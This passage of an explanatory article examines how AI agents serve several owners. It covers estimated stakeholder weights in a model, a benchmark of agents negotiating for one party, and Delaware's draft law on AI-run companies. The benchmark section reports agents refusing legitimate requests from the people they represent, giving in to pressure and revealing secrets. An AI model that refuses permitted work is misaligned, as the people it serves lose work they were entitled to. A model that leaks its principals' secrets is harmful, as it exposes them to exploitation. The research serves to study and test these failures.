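W₁ to W₄ are the four groups' gains, and θ₁ to θ₄ are their weights, which add up to 1. ρ determines how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and one plan gives them 100 and 0 while another gives them 36 each. If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, so the uneven plan scores 50 and the even plan scores 36. If ρ is 0.5, the uneven plan scores 25 and the even plan still scores 36. Owners who agree on the weights could therefore still disagree about ρ.

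Foster and Rawski assumed that the model is more likely to choose options with higher scores, then found the weights and the ρ that best explained its choices. They did this three times. The first time, the model had no information about the firm. The second time, a prompt described the firm's industry, type and aims. The third time, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model for each type of firm, using 10,000 examples of decisions that fitted a chosen set of weights.

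| What the model had | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the firm | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Prompt for a profit-maximizing firm | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning for profit (target 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt for a firm that balances all four groups | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning for balance (target 0.25 each) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
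| Prompt for a nonprofit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning for a nonprofit (target 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

By default, the model gave almost three-quarters of the weight to shareholders and employees. A prompt about maximizing profit shifted weight from customers and society to shareholders, while employees kept about as much as before. Fine-tuning came closer to the targets but still put 27% of the weight on the wrong groups in the profit-maximizing firm, 10% in the balanced firm and 21% in the nonprofit. With prompts alone, the figures were 43%, 26% and 30%, but the prompts described each firm in words, so the model could hardly have matched exact numbers.

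Newer and larger models may follow such instructions much better than this one did, but the method of measuring them is more widely useful. Before hiring an agent, Alice and Bob could give it a thousand invented decisions and estimate how much weight it would give each person. They could easily detect an agent that was told to weigh them equally but gave Alice 70% of the weight.

The same method would work less well on the decisions of an agent already running a firm. In the experiment, the model knew what every option would do, but a real manager has to forecast. If it raises wages, it may do so because it cares about employees or because it expects better pay to reduce resignations and increase profit. Its past choices alone can't show which explanation is right, just as a vote for Steady couldn't show whether the voter had Bob's reasons or Carol's.

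Foster and Rawski also acknowledge that their approach assumes leaders can state consistent priorities in advance, and that it may work less well in organizations with several centers of power. Owners who disagree have no shared set of priorities to use as the target for fine-tuning.

### Pressure from outsiders

An agent also has to keep to its owners' priorities when it deals with other people. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which an agent represents one party and talks to another whose interests may conflict. In one example, the agent is asking $15,000 for a used car whose owner would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price and pretends to be in a hurry.

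In the main comparison of 13 models, nine failed the person they represented in less than 20% of cases, by revealing secrets, giving in to pressure or refusing reasonable requests. Three others failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests from that person. Li and Shi tried special instructions and extra training, but methods that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because its agents handle phone disputes for customers.

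An agent with several owners has more information to keep confidential, because outsiders can exploit the owners' disagreement. A supplier that learns how badly Alice wants Expand can charge more for the new equipment. A rival that learns of Bob's doubts can offer to buy his half and block the plan.

### A shop with an AI manager

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock, sets prices, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes the shop as an experiment, launched in April 2026, to see how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own.

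An experiment like this tests an agent's competence. A test of how an agent handles disagreement among owners would need a different design, such as one owner who wants low prices for the neighborhood and another who wants the most profit, with both able to overrule the agent. MetaDAO's organizations have many owners, but there is no good public evidence that an AI agent manages any of them.

Several American states already recognize businesses that people govern through blockchain software, according to Quinn. Delaware is considering a law under which an AI agent itself would be a company's legally recognized manager. Delaware's company law has a wide reach because nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

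### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's draft law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new legal form called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would run the business and keep a signed record of everything it did. The company would have a single owner, called the *member*, who would supply the capital, receive the profits, choose the AI agent and be able to change its training.

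Two documents would guide the agent. A public certificate must include a statement of purpose that describes in reasonable detail what the business does. An operating agreement governs relations between the member and the company, binds the AI agent, and must summarize how the agent works and how its makers trained it. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision, but neither document has to contain a rule for scoring plans. For example, "make and sell kitchen equipment" would be a lawful purpose, and it would allow the agent to choose either Expand or Steady.

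Under the draft, a member who lets the company act outside its stated purpose, and who knew or should have known it was doing so, becomes liable for the consequences. A broad purpose lowers that risk but also leaves more decisions to the agent. Owners who can't agree on a goal might prefer a vague purpose for both reasons.

At first, AICs could exist only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state exempts businesses from some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice, would decide who could take part. Applicants would have to describe the risks, explain how they would end the trial safely, and swear that they could shut the agent down. Each trial could last up to 24 months.

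Before dealing with anyone, the company would have to disclose that the trial was temporary and that Delaware didn't endorse it. The official in charge could suspend the trial immediately on reasonable suspicion that the company had broken the law, gone beyond its purpose or harmed the state's residents.

Read literally, the draft would also stop an AIC from serving ordinary shoppers. It allows trials only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Andon Market couldn't operate under that wording. The wording may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also refers to consumer protection.

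### One member with many owners

An AIC can have only one member, so there can be no disagreement between members within the company. The operating agreement can't change this limit, and the member can sell its interest only as a whole, to a single buyer.

But the sandbox accepts applications only from organizations, and the successful applicant has to become the company's member. Although the draft's general rules would allow an individual to be a member, every member in the trial would be a corporation, partnership, trust or limited liability company (LLC), any of which can have many owners. Because the AIC can't have a second member, those owners' disagreements would occur within the organization that owns the AIC rather than in the AIC.

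Alice and Bob, for example, could set up an equally owned LLC as the sole member of an AIC. The LLC would name one person, its member representative, to act for it. Either owner could use that job to order the plan they preferred, Expand for Alice or Steady for Bob. The draft contains no rule on how a member with several owners should make decisions. That would depend on the LLC's agreement and ordinary company law, so Alice and Bob would still have to choose between an average, a vote and a betting market.

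If the results on arranging meetings are a guide, the arrangement has a practical advantage, because the agent would get its orders from one person and wouldn't have to keep track of two. But it might never learn that the owners disagreed. In that case, it couldn't warn them of a spurious agreement or suggest a side payment.

Bob would also have fewer rights than a direct owner. Under the draft, the member, here the LLC, may inspect any of the AIC's records, and only the member may sue in the company's name. Bob would therefore need the LLC's cooperation, or a right under its own rules, to find out what the agent had done. The member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but the draft doesn't list any duty that the AI agent owes to the people behind the member.

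Some of the draft's rules could bring the owners' disagreement to a head:

- The member can rewrite the statement of purpose at any time by filing an amendment. Owners who want a goal that a bare majority can't overturn would have to protect it in the LLC's agreement.
- Either the member or the AI agent may decide to pay out profits. If Alice wants to reinvest the money and Bob wants to spend it, the agent could settle the matter before they had discussed it.
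- If the company loses its AI agent, the member has to choose another within 30 days and run the business until then. Alice and Bob would suddenly have to make decisions together that the agent had been making for them.

The sandbox committee could deal with part of this without a change to the draft. It is allowed to ask applicants for any further information it wants, so it could require each applicant to explain how its owners set the agent's goal and what happens if they disagree.

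### Who pays when the agent causes harm

Under the draft, an AIC is liable for its own debts. The member isn't liable for them simply because it is the member or because the company acted on the member's behalf, as long as the company had adequate capital at the time. This protection doesn't cover a member that uses the company to commit fraud or willfully violate the law.

The capital requirement weakens the protection. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. If the minimum were $100,000, a company with $300,000 in assets and $150,000 in debts would pass, because it would need more than $250,000 in assets. If it then lost a lawsuit for $200,000, its debts would rise to $350,000 and it would need more than $450,000 in assets. The member would have to add more than $150,000, and creditors could enforce that duty.

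Alice and Bob's LLC would have to pay the bill. Bob might refuse to contribute to a loss from a plan he had opposed. The LLC would normally protect both owners' personal savings, so creditors could recover little if the LLC itself had little money. The draft guards against this by requiring applicants to prove they have adequate capital, but it leaves the owners to decide in advance how they would share a loss.

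The draft is stricter about what an AI agent knows. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent stores or could work out from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intends any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A company would therefore struggle to excuse a foreseeable harm by arguing that nobody had mentioned it to the agent. But these presumptions apply to the company and its agent, so they wouldn't prove that the member knew anything.

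### The argument over the bill

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the law. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will do business with or without legal recognition. If the United States doesn't offer agents a legal status, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move abroad or to anonymous networks that no court can reach. An AIC would give injured people an entity to sue and would leave a record of what the agent did.

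They also call democratically made law "the ultimate source of AI alignment". This claim is most convincing when an agent might harm outsiders, as with the polluted river. Like social norms, law helps the agent less in choosing between Expand and Steady.

The state has money at stake too. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs could generate. The draft would tax each AIC $1,000 a year.

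Most of the published criticism concerns liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the protection for members seemed too generous and that its supporters hadn't adequately justified it. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He also reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work. The duty to top up the company's capital partly supports her doubt, at least while the company stays in business.

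James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26, 2026. He asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's role in the proposal, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting states' AI projects. According to TechSpot, he is concerned that owners and investors could escape liability for harm. The governor's office replied that it was reviewing the letter.

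Quinn draws attention to the draft's secrecy. It would exempt the records that companies give the state from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court. The committee would have to publish a report within six months of the last trial but could leave out confidential details. If a dispute between a member's owners caused an AI agent to go wrong, the public might never hear of it.

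As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Jenkins and TechSpot, both citing the news site Spotlight Delaware, say it is likely to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. The law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.
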